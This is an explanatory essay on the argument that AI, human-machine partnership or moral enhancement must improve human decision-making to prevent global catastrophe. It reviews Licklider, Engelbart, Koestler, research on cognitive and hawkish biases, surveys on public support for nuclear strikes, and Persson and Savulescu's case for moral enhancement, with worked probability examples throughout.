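# The argument that AI or human-machine integration must improve human decisions to avert global catastrophe

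## The argument and where it comes from

Some scientists, engineers and philosophers hold that human judgement is no longer good enough for the technologies people control, and that artificial intelligence (AI), or a combination of people and machines, must improve it before a disaster occurs. The idea took shape during the Cold War, after nuclear weapons gave a few governments the means to devastate much of the world. Its supporters differ mainly over the solution. Some want machines to advise leaders, others want to change the leaders themselves with drugs or brain implants, and a few would let a machine make the decisions.

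Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. People now command means of global destruction.
2. Human judgement has stable defects, among them bias, aggression and a concern that stops at one's own group.
3. Those defects make a global catastrophe likely.
4. AI, or a human-machine combination, would judge better.
5. Nothing else would suffice in time.

The conclusion is that people must improve their judgement in this way.

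A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms human well-being worldwide. The narrower term "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt everything within two centuries. The argument only needs the risk of a global catastrophe, so its third premise is easier to defend than a forecast of extinction.

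A cognitive bias is a systematic, repeatable error in judgement, unlike a random mistake, which ordinary institutions already handle fairly well. Suppose that *n* advisers each estimate how likely an enemy is to attack, that they all share a bias *b*, and that each adds an independent random error with variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is *b*² + σ²/*n*. Adding advisers shrinks only the second term, so the shared bias remains. Aggression and narrow concern are defects of motive rather than estimation. A leader could forecast the result of a war perfectly and still want the war, so a machine that corrected only forecasts would not make that leader less dangerous.

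All five premises are largely empirical. Few people dispute that the weapons exist, and psychologists can test for the defects. The claim that the defects make catastrophe likely is harder to establish, because it depends on a rate and a period. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an illustrative yearly risk of one per cent comes to about 63 per cent over a century. The claim also depends on the defects being the cause. Some disasters come from coordination failures, in which each party acts sensibly on its own incentives but the collective outcome is bad, and curing individual bias would do little about those. Experiments can test the fourth premise, that machines would judge better, but deciding what counts as better is partly a question of value.

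The word "must" depends on the fifth premise. Without it, the other four show only that AI might be one useful measure among several, alongside arms control, slower launch procedures or better-run governments. To establish the fifth premise, an advocate would have to show that every alternative, alone or combined with others, is too weak or too slow, and that the machines will be ready sooner. The advocate would also have to show that the machines would remove more risk than they add. A system that halved a yearly risk of one per cent but added a new risk of 0.6 per cent through its own failures would leave the world slightly worse off.

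### From advice to replacement

The proposals differ in how much of the decision they leave to an unaltered human. Augmentation means improving a decision that a person still makes, while replacement means transferring the decision to a machine.

| Position on the scale | What the machine or treatment does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Finds, calculates and displays what the decision requires | A person |
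| Advice | Recommends a course of action | A person, who may refuse |
| Enhancement | Alters motives or judgement, by drugs or other means | A person, though a changed one |
| Merger | Exchanges signals with the brain while the decision is under way | Person and machine, perhaps inseparably |
| Partial replacement | Decides within limits, or unless someone intervenes | A machine, with people handling exceptions |
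| Full replacement | Decides, and perhaps chooses the goals too | A machine |

Preparation, advice and enhancement are all forms of augmentation. Merger may also be one, depending on whether the person could have decided otherwise. Enhancement by drugs needs no computer, but its advocates share the AI advocates' concern that unreliable people control dangerous weapons. Each group presents its own solution as the only sufficient one.

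The line between AI advising people and replacing them is less clear in practice than in a table. An officer who has ten minutes to decide, and no information independent of the AI's recommendation, may be making the decision in name only.

### Machines to think with

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had that time pressure in mind when he proposed a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He conceded that it was easy to overdramatise the "ten-minute war", but thought it dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical military decision. With the computers of his day, a commander would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer and wait until the following week for the answer, by which time the battle would be over. Licklider wanted computers that could take part in the thinking as it happened.

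In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data. Once he spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then learned what he needed to know in a few seconds. Licklider conceded that the sample was inadequate, since he was its only subject. The record is even weaker as evidence for a stable defect in human judgement, because he measured clerical delay. His diagnosis of the human side does not cover aggression or bias.

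In Licklider's scheme, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between and made elementary evaluations of suggested actions where the statistics allowed. He also left very improbable situations to people, and remarked that their combined probability is often much too large to neglect. For example, a thousand contingencies, each with a chance of one in ten thousand, have a combined probability of about one in ten. Leaving these situations to people is hard to reconcile with the later argument, because a decision on which a global catastrophe depends is likely to be a rare and unrehearsed case of this kind.

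Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He also described some large computer-centred systems in which machines had already largely replaced people, and the operators mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiosis.

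Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the fullest early statement of augmentation. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions, and included the problems of diplomats and executives. His reason was that population and gross product were growing fast, but the complexity of human problems "grows still faster", while solutions became more urgent as activity grew quicker and more global. Engelbart was comparing complexity with economic and demographic growth, and he did not say in that sentence that problems had outgrown human ability. The version in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) is almost identical.

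Engelbart (1986) makes the stronger claim in a memoir. He recalled working out in 1951, as a young engineer in search of a purpose, that multiplying a problem's complexity by its urgency gives a fair measure of its difficulty. He concluded that difficulty was increasing "at a greater rate than our ability to cope". When two quantities multiply, their growth rates roughly add, so difficulty would grow faster than either complexity or urgency alone. For illustration, if complexity grew at three per cent a year and urgency at two, difficulty would grow at about five. Engelbart wrote only of what would follow "if one invented a measure" for each quantity, so the claim remained an intuition, and the memoir reports it more than thirty years after the event.

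Engelbart's work also gives doubtful support to the premise that human defects are stable. In the 1962 report he thought it unlikely that native intelligence limited what a given person could achieve. He placed the limit in the means that a culture supplies, which he sorted into artifacts, language, methodology and training, and all of these can be redesigned. In his main illustration, an architect uses a computer display to try out a building on a hillside, check whether sun glare from a window will blind drivers, and follow the future occupants through their day, all without any change to the architect's brain. Engelbart did regard computers as the logical next step, but three of his four kinds of means are not machines, which counts against the idea that only machinery could suffice. He also had reservations about grand remedies, and remarked in the memoir that a crusade might achieve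 its sweeping change but produce side effects bad enough to make its author regret it.

### A flaw in the species

In *The Ghost in the Machine*, the novelist and essayist Koestler (1967) asked whether the human species was a gigantic evolutionary mistake. According to *Into orbit*, a hostile review by the psychiatrist William Sargant (1967), Koestler argued that the older and newer structures of the brain coordinate badly, which splits thought from emotion and leaves a paranoid, self-destructive streak in everyone. Koestler called this a "schizophysiology built into our species". He thought the best remaining hope was a hormone to counteract it, which authorities might put in the tap water of whole countries, and that the world would be ready for disarmament only after that.

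Koestler's better-known phrase about a "potentially fatal engineering error" in our native equipment comes from *Janus*, his later summary of his writings on science, reviewed in The New York Review of Books in April 1978. He argued there too that a biological malfunction needs a biological corrective. If the flaw is in the tissue, education, treaties and better institutions can only treat symptoms. This is the clearest early argument for the premise that nothing else would suffice, and it depends entirely on his account of the anatomy being right.

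Critics thought Koestler had the anatomy wrong. The reviewer of *Janus* denied that evolution had stacked a reasoning brain on top of an emotional one, since brains evolve by reorganisation and not by addition. The reviewer also pointed out that Koestler had taken the killing of one's own kind as nearly unique to humans, whereas infanticide is widespread among animals, from lions to langur monkeys. Sargant objected on clinical grounds that paranoia differs from the suggestibility of ordinary people who join mass movements, because paranoid people tend to be solitary and hard to sway. He added that people respond so differently to every drug that no standard dose in the water could change them all alike. Bernard Crick (1982) objected, among other things, that the species had survived and flourished despite its supposed defect, and that such a hypothesis could not guide public policy.

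The broader claim that people are dangerously aggressive or biased may still be true, but these points remove one reason for thinking the problem cannot be fixed by ordinary means.

In 1971 the psychologist Kenneth Clark narrowed the proposed treatment from whole populations to the people in charge. He did so in "The Pathos of Power", his presidential address to the American Psychological Association. In a sentence that an interviewer read back to him in Columbia University's oral history *Kenneth Clark* (2006), he said that leaders and those who aspire to power should have to "accept and use the earliest perfected form of psychotechnological, biochemical intervention". The treatment was meant to ensure that they used power positively and to reduce or block their ability to use it destructively. Time's *A Pill for Peace?* reported that Clark wanted to assure the public that leaders "would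 not or could not sacrifice them" to their own egos.

Clark conceded, with the words "earliest perfected form", that no such drug existed. He argued that the danger was great enough to require a cure, but there was not yet evidence that a cure was possible. He expected objections on grounds of liberty and answered them by telling Columbia University's interviewer that people in a nuclear age still defined freedom in seventeenth-century terms. He received clippings from all over the world, estimated that 90 per cent were negative, and thought the proposal was probably the most misunderstood idea he had ever communicated.

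In reply to Clark, a letter from Stanford University School of Medicine (1971) described an earlier thought experiment in which the ideal biological weapon was a virus that made the enemy purely pacifist. People would resist it to the death with every weapon they had, because of what it would do to them. The same logic applies to a voluntary pill. A government whose leaders took it first would appear to have disarmed itself, so each government would have reason to wait for the others, even if they would all prefer a world of medicated leaders. Clark's remedy for bad judgement therefore runs into a coordination failure that better pharmacology could not solve. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu later revived the biomedical approach under the name of moral enhancement.

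Stephen Hawking's much-quoted remark belongs to this second tradition, although he made it in the age of AI. In February 2015 he showed a competition winner round a London museum, and she asked which human shortcoming he would alter and which virtue he would magnify. The Science Museum's *Prof Hawking gives Guest of Honour a tour of the Museum* reports that he chose to alter aggression and magnify empathy. He said aggression might have helped people to survive in "caveman days" but "now it threatens to destroy us all", and that a major nuclear war would end civilisation and might end the human race.

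The remark supports the first three premises as the opinion of an eminent physicist who was speaking outside his field and offered no data. It doesn't support the other two, because Hawking did not mention AI or propose a way to correct aggression. HuffPost UK's *Stephen Hawking Calls Aggression The Human Failing He'd Most Like To Correct* (2015) also reported his belief in a different safeguard, space travel, on which he thought the future of the human race depended. Settlements beyond Earth might reduce existential risk by saving the species from extinction, but they would not protect the billions of people caught in a nuclear war on Earth. Moran Cerf and Adam Waytz have since expressed a similar fear of human beings, whom they consider a greater danger than AI.

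## Do human bias and aggression make catastrophe likely?

Hawking offered no data for his view that aggression threatens everyone, but psychologists have measured many of the defects that he and earlier writers had in mind. Their experiments can show that people make consistent errors, or that they favour violence in some circumstances. Those errors make a catastrophe likely only if they also lead to dangerous choices and governments' decision procedures fail to correct them.

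Much of the psychological case comes from a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He suggested that if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake, since few people would want that outcome. His case therefore rests more on bias than on aggression. Of the errors he lists, availability, overconfidence and scope neglect matter most for rare disasters.

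### Misjudging rare disasters

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, researchers counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. The heuristic can therefore make people worry too much about vivid risks and too little about unprecedented ones, such as human extinction. People on flood plains, for example, tend to treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst they need to worry about.

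Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy warrants. Researchers asked people for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Out of 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the ranges, when about 20 should have. Experts did badly too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, each giving a range that should have had an even chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128.

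Scope neglect is the tendency to respond only weakly to the size of a problem. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People respond somewhat more when human lives are at stake. When researchers multiplied the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by about 600, the amount people would pay to remove it rose about fourfold. A government that responded the same way would spend far too little on preventing the largest disasters.

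Yudkowsky wrote before psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many well-known experiments, including some on cognitive bias, and failed to get the original results. The evidence for overconfidence was already particularly strong. A 1982 review of 34 experiments by 23 researchers overwhelmingly found too much confidence. Many studies of what people would pay for public goods have found scope neglect, though its strength varies. For availability, people's errors about causes of death are better established than the explanation for them. People may overestimate homicides because murders are easy to recall or because they wrongly assume that newspapers report a fair sample of deaths, and the newspaper correlations fit both explanations.

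Yudkowsky also warned readers against using these findings to win arguments, because anyone can find a bias to explain away an unwelcome opinion. He noted that estimating the yearly chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record. Similarly, the claim that human defects make catastrophe likely needs more evidence than a list of biases, because even well-replicated biases do not establish a yearly probability.

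### Dividing a budget among existential risks

Yudkowsky complained that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) of Princeton University reported such an experiment in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. They asked American adults to imagine running an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. Each participant divided a hypothetical $100 million among efforts to prevent three independent disasters, aiming to minimise the chance that any of them happened. Participants were first told how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. The researchers wrote 120 such problems and gave each person six.

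Humanity must survive every hazard to avoid extinction, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate survival chances. If the chances of surviving two hazards are 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of surviving both is 0.45. Adding 0.1 to the first chance raises this to 0.54, adding 0.1 to the second raises it only to 0.50, and splitting the improvement equally gives about 0.52. So if the same spending buys the same improvement for either hazard, the money should go to the worse one. Raising a survival chance from 4 to 9 per cent can even do more good than raising another from 40 to 80 per cent, because 0.09 × 0.40 is 0.036 and 0.04 × 0.80 is only 0.032.

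Elga and colleagues derived the general rule. For each risk, let *s* be the starting chance of surviving it, *a* the amount by which the full budget would raise that chance, and *v* the share of the budget spent on it. The planner wants to maximise the product of (*s* + *av*) over all the risks. A little more spending on one risk raises the product in proportion to *a*/(*s* + *av*), which equals 1/(*s*/*a* + *v*). Each extra dollar should therefore go wherever *s*/*a* + *v* is lowest, until this sum is equal for all the funded risks. If *k* risks receive money and their average ratio of *s* to *a* is *c*, the best share for each is 1/*k* + *c* − *s*/*a*.

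For example, if one risk has *s* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.4, and another has *s* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.3, their ratios are 1.25 and 2, which average 1.625. The rule gives 87.5 per cent of the budget to the first risk and 12.5 per cent to the second, for a joint survival chance of about 0.542, compared with 0.525 for an even split.

Participants spread their money too evenly. Entropy, which measures how even a split is, averaged 1.03 for their allocations and 0.83 for the optimal ones, where an equal three-way split scores about 1.10. Participants responded fairly well to how far money could reduce a risk, but they gave too little to the risks that people were least likely to survive. A simple model fitted to their choices was compared with the version that best reproduced the optimal allocations. Participants' weight on how far money could reduce a risk was about four-fifths of the weight in that version,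 and their weight on survival chances was only about a quarter.

A second experiment tested whether the presentation had caused the poor results. One group saw the effect of spending as an increase in the chance of survival, and another also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance. Neither group did better. In the second group, 59 per cent failed a check question, compared with about 35 per cent in the original experiment, so the extra number seems to have confused people.

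Elga and colleagues recruited about 3,600 people across three samples but excluded those who did not finish or failed the check, leaving 2,072. They acknowledged that policymakers might answer differently, and that real spending usually has diminishing returns, whereas their problems assumed a constant return. The participants were also relying on intuition for a problem that a spreadsheet can solve. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk it would leave, which would be a very modest form of augmentation.

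People also misjudge extinction risks when their own money is at stake. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent risk of losing their accumulated bonus and any chance to earn more. Every £0.02 they invested halved the risk in that round. They spent too much against small risks and too little against larger ones, and went "extinct" more often than they would have with the best strategy.

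Some apparent errors are disagreements about value. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, who agreed that humanity should prevent its own extinction but did not generally regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive at the time could hold that view without reasoning badly. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when asked about an animal species, and that difference is harder to defend.

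### Why hawks have an advantage

While some biases leave people exposed to existing dangers by distorting safety budgets, others could create danger by making war more likely. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argue that almost all known biases favour hawks, meaning people inclined towards suspicion, hostility and aggression in a conflict. They imagine a leader who hears advice from a hawk and a dove. They think biases make the hawk's case more persuasive than it should be, even if the leader has no taste for violence.

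One reason human bias might make catastrophe likely is that people overrate themselves. In one survey, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution. If two governments each give themselves a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, at least one overestimates its chances, but both may choose to fight. In a wargame, where players make decisions in a simulated conflict, those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, although the effect was statistically significant only for men.

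People also explain an opponent's behaviour too much by character and too little by circumstances. In a classic experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and thought the essays revealed the writers' real opinions, even when they knew the writers had not chosen which side to argue. A government that makes this error will take a rival's defensive move as proof of hostility. It will tend to assume that circumstances forced the rival to make a conciliatory move, so neither move reduces its suspicion.

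Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, makes conflicts harder to resolve by negotiation. Students who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to part with it, while students without one valued it at $3.50. If governments feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, each will want its rival to scrap 20 per cent of its weapons in return for scrapping 10 per cent of its own. They could then fail to agree on equal cuts that would make both safer. A dislike of losses can also prolong a war. Most people prefer a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the expected loss is identical, and leaders who are losing a war are similarly tempted to gamble on one more offensive.

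Kahneman and Renshon find another such error in Israel's debate in the 1970s over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. The territory would certainly have helped Israel in a war, but returning it might make war less likely. The overall risk of defeat is the chance of war multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose that keeping the land meant a 50 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance of losing it, while returning the land meant a 10 per cent chance of war and a 30 per cent chance of losing it. Returning the land would then cut the overall risk of defeat from 5 per cent to 3. People who think only about how the war would go miss this benefit. Kahneman and Renshon take the decades of peace after the return as strong evidence that the hawks were wrong.

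They treat these claims as hypotheses. Their evidence for the biases came mostly from experiments that had nothing to do with war, and they concede that nobody can prove that a bias caused a given decision. Counting the biases that favour each side is also a poor guide to their combined strength, since one strong bias could outweigh several weak ones. Their argument gives a good reason to expect more conflict than unbiased leaders would produce, but it doesn't show how much more.

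### Public support for nuclear strikes

Surveys offer more direct evidence about aggression. In a study published in 2017, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American troops. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, about 56 per cent approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48 per cent approved of one that would kill two million. The number of Iranians killed for each American saved rose from five to 100, yet approval fell by only eight percentage points. Around 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered either strike.

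Paul Slovic, a researcher on the psychology of risk, repeated and extended the experiment with colleagues in 2020. They found that support for a strike rose steadily with support for the death penalty, deportation of immigrants, restrictions on abortion and opposition to gun control. They took this as a sign of punitiveness, a wish to punish people who seem to deserve it. In Slovic's later work with Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser, women were generally more willing than men to approve a strike, and their comments stressed protecting the troops. Concern for one's own side can evidently also make mass killing acceptable to people who have little interest in punishment.

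The later study also varied how many American lives the strike would save. Support rose with the number but stayed fairly high even when the number was low, and some people approved when the question mentioned no lives saved. The study also varied the options. When respondents could choose between no strike, a bomb that would kill 100,000 people and a bomb that would kill two million, more of them chose the smaller bomb than when they were offered only one bomb. The larger bomb made the smaller one look moderate, which is known in marketing as the decoy effect. The study was still under review when Scientific American described it in 2025.

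These surveys make it hard to believe that a moral taboo alone prevents nuclear war. They are weaker evidence about what a president would do, since respondents knew that their answers would kill nobody and provoke no retaliation.

The historical record doesn't settle how likely catastrophe is either. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly chance of nuclear use has been constant, 81 years without an attack are compatible with any yearly chance up to about 3.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Over a century, a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent would mean about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, while 3.6 per cent would mean about 97 per cent. Nuclear near misses help to narrow that range, though several began with faulty equipment rather than human bias or aggression.

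### When a bias is useful

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that when information is scarce and the future is hard to predict, a mental shortcut that ignores some of the evidence can be more accurate than an elaborate calculation. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose a thorough method has no bias but a variance of 9, because it reacts to random noise in the data, while a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. The expected squared error is 9 for the thorough method and 5 for the simple rule, so switching to the thorough method would remove the bias but make the estimates less accurate on average.

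Shortcuts of this kind work best when people can learn from experience which ones to trust, as a doctor can after seeing hundreds of cases of a disease. No leader has had that much practice with nuclear crises. Gigerenzer's point is therefore a good reason to test a proposed improvement before adopting it, but a weaker reason to trust human instincts about unprecedented disasters.

The political scientist Dominic Johnson, who also led the wargame study of overconfidence, goes further in *Strategic Instincts* (2020), arguing that some biases can give leaders and states an advantage. Confidence can keep a country fighting through early defeats, for example, and suspicion can alert it to a real enemy. Kahneman and Renshon concede that in the most obvious case, Europe in the 1930s, more politicians should have attributed Hitler's actions to his character and fewer to Germany's treatment after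 the First World War.

A bias that gives one state an advantage can still endanger everyone. If boldness wins territory in nine crises and causes a nuclear war in the tenth, the nine successes will have looked like proof of good judgement. Johnson shows that bias has benefits as well as harms, but nuclear weapons make the harms much greater.

### Groups and institutions

Leaders rarely decide alone, but their advisers may not correct their mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that Kahneman and Renshon had linked to hawkish choices, such as rejecting an offer because an adversary made it and taking risks to avoid losses. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. It made little difference whether a group had a leader or its members decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than similar-minded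 ones. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making".

This is what one would expect if all the members share a bias. But governments do more than pool opinions. For example, a legislature can refuse to fund a war, and a rule can force a delay. Experienced advisers may also behave differently from the members of an experimental group, although *No Substitute for Experience (2017)* describes psychological effects of experience that can be good or bad. The experiments are evidence against the hope that discussion alone will correct a leader, but they don't show how well checks and balances work.

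### An arms race between unbiased people

Some catastrophes would be coordination failures, which can happen without any bias. Suppose two countries each choose whether to build a new weapon. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to country A, and the second is its value to country B.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

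If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and so does B. Both arm and get 2, when they could have had 3 by holding back. Perfectly accurate forecasts would not help, because the leaders have made no error. They need to change the incentives, perhaps through coordination tools or an agreement with inspections and penalties.

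Bias matters again if the payoffs change slightly. Suppose that arming against a country that restrains itself is worth only 2, because the weapon is expensive and wins nothing. Arming then yields 2 whatever the rival does. If *q* is the probability that the rival restrains itself, holding back is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, which is more than 2 when *q* is above one half. If *q* is actually 0.6, a government that estimates it correctly will hold back, but one whose suspicion lowers its estimate to 0.4 will arm, and its rival may then have to do the same. How much bias contributes to arms races depends on which of these situations real rivals are in, and they may not know.

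Correcting narrow concern would change the outcome. If both countries in the original table cared about the other's payoff as much as their own, each would try to maximise the total. Both would then hold back, because restraint gives a higher total whether the rival holds back (6 rather than 5) or arms (5 rather than 4). The objection from coordination failure is therefore strong against plans that only correct people's reasoning, but weaker against plans that change their motives. Even so, if only one country became generous, it would get 1 and its rival 4. Clark's pill for leaders faced the same difficulty.

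People may also neglect extinction risk without making a mistake. *The Paradox of Doom (2025)* presents an economic model in which people who come to believe that extinction is more likely also become more impatient, since they are less likely to be around to enjoy a distant benefit. If they discount the future at 2 per cent a year plus the yearly extinction risk they believe they face, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 35 per cent of its value when the believed risk is 0.1 per cent, but about 14 per cent when it is 2 per cent. They therefore become less willing to invest in safety as the danger grows, and better information about the risk could weaken the incentive to reduce it. The argument applies only to a risk that people think they cannot protect themselves against, and a project that would clearly remove the danger could still be worth paying for.

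### Ordinary remedies for bias

The cognitive scientists Zoé Roy-Stang and Jim Davies (2025) review ways to reduce bias in decisions about AI, many of which would apply to other dangers. They sort the remedies by who would use them. Governments and charities can present information in ways that help their audiences reason, and individuals can allow for a listener's bias in conversation. People can also correct their own habits when taking in information, and organisations can build corrections into their procedures and software. The review concentrates on these habits and procedures.

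To counter availability bias, the paper recommends listing many possible risks and solutions before choosing any, a step that organisations can make compulsory. People also tend to believe claims they hear repeatedly, so social media platforms could limit how often they show a user the same message, or remind users to consider whether a claim is true. Fact-checking also helps but is expensive. Because people best remember the first and last items on a list, staff could give each policymaker the same options in a different random order. To stop people from neglecting how often similar projects have failed, Davies and Roy-Stang suggest graphs and interactive tools that let users draw samples from a range of possible outcomes.

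Much of the evidence for these methods comes from other kinds of decision, and the review recommends experiments to test whether the biases appear as predicted in work on AI. But most of the methods are cheap and need little or no AI, so they are among the alternatives that the fifth premise has to rule out.

Changing a procedure may work better than warning people about their biases. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city had been negligent for failing to guard against a flood. Of those who knew that the flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city was negligent. In another group, who were also told about the flood but instructed not to let hindsight influence them, 56 per cent agreed. Training people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities helped more, but 19 per cent of the correct answers still fell outside the ranges they were 98 per cent sure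 of, down from 34 per cent.

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, varied the options listed in a hypothetical nuclear crisis. More people decided against a strike when the list included "don't launch" than when it included only ways of attacking, although they could have refused in either case. Weiner told Scientific American that advisers should always present that option to a president as prominently as the others.

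## Moral enhancement and AI moral advisers

Giving a president a better list of options helps only if the president wants to avoid a disaster. Persson and Savulescu worried about people who would welcome a disaster, and concluded that better reasoning would not be enough. Since 2008 they have argued for moral enhancement, which means improving people's motives or moral judgements by biomedical or other means. Savulescu later worked on a milder alternative, an AI moral adviser that helps people reason about what is right but leaves the choice to them.

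### The case for better motives

The argument starts from the claim that people can do harm more easily than good. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, point out that most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day they chose. Few drivers ever get the chance to save as many lives, because that requires both a threat to a group of people and the means to stop it. A life also depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them can end it. Suppose a city's safety depends on 100 independent safeguards. An attacker has to defeat only one, so the city's protectors must keep all of them working. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all 100 work is only about 90 per cent.

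Persson and Savulescu use the term "Ultimate Harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. Nobody can do as much good, because no single act can guarantee that worthwhile life continues for ever.

The philosopher John Harris, the most persistent critic of Persson and Savulescu, rejected their starting claim that harming people is easier than helping them. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he compared a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 with Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped to overpower a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people to Detroit in 2009. He added that giving 32 children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes about as long as the shooting did. Persson and Savulescu replied that such rescues are rare and usually depend on years of work by others. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox lasted from 1967 to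 1977 and had to cover every country, whereas a deliberate release of the virus could start a global epidemic much sooner. Harris may be right about many individual cases, but the argument requires only that defenders cannot reliably stop a few kinds of attack.

For most of history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150. Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue in *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from their book of the same name, that life in such groups shaped moral feelings that now cause trouble. People feel worse about causing harm than about failing to prevent it. They care most about the near future and about those who are close or similar to them, and they feel less responsible when many others contribute to the same harm. These feelings leave people poorly equipped to deal with climate change, because billions of people each add an imperceptible amount of damage, most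 of which will fall on strangers and later generations.

Savulescu and Persson doubt that democracy can compensate for voters' biases. According to the jury theorem, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With 10,001 independent voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if bias lowers each voter's accuracy to 49 per cent. Savulescu and Persson infer from human psychology that voters are more likely to be wrong than right about climate policy, but they offer no measurement. Voters who rely on the same newspapers also don't make mistakes independently, so real electorates would be less predictable than the theorem implies.

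The last step is about cognitive enhancement, or improving memory, reasoning or other mental abilities, for instance with drugs or implants. It would make dangerous people more capable along with everyone else, and if it sped up science, it would also speed up the spread of weapons. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted moral enhancement to accompany it. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020) quotes their 2008 conclusion that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. Koestler had wanted to put his hormone in the tap water for a similar reason.

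### How complete the treatment must be

A short calculation shows why they wanted to reach everyone. Suppose 1,000 people could each cause a disaster, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The formula for a repeated yearly risk applies too, with each person's year counted as a separate chance. The table gives the results for several possible treatments.

| Effect of the treatment | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years |
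|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 99% |
| Halves every person's chance of acting | 4.9% | 92% |
| Makes 900 of the 1,000 harmless | 1.0% | 39% |
| Makes 990 of the 1,000 harmless | 0.1% | 4.9% |

Halving everyone's chance of acting barely changes the risk of a disaster within 50 years. To bring that risk down to 10 per cent, the treatment would have to remove about 98 per cent of the yearly danger. Halving the yearly danger would still lengthen the average wait for a disaster from about 10 years to about 20, which might give people time to find something better. A voluntary programme might do much worse than the results in the table, since treating 900 people would achieve nothing if the 100 who refused were the only ones who would ever have acted.

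The numbers are invented, but the calculation also weakens the claim that moral enhancement is necessary. Governments could use secure laboratories and controls on dangerous materials to cut the number of capable people from 1,000 to 20 without changing anyone's motives. The 50-year risk would then be about 9.5 per cent. The calculation supports reducing the danger greatly, whether by changing people's motives or by limiting their means.

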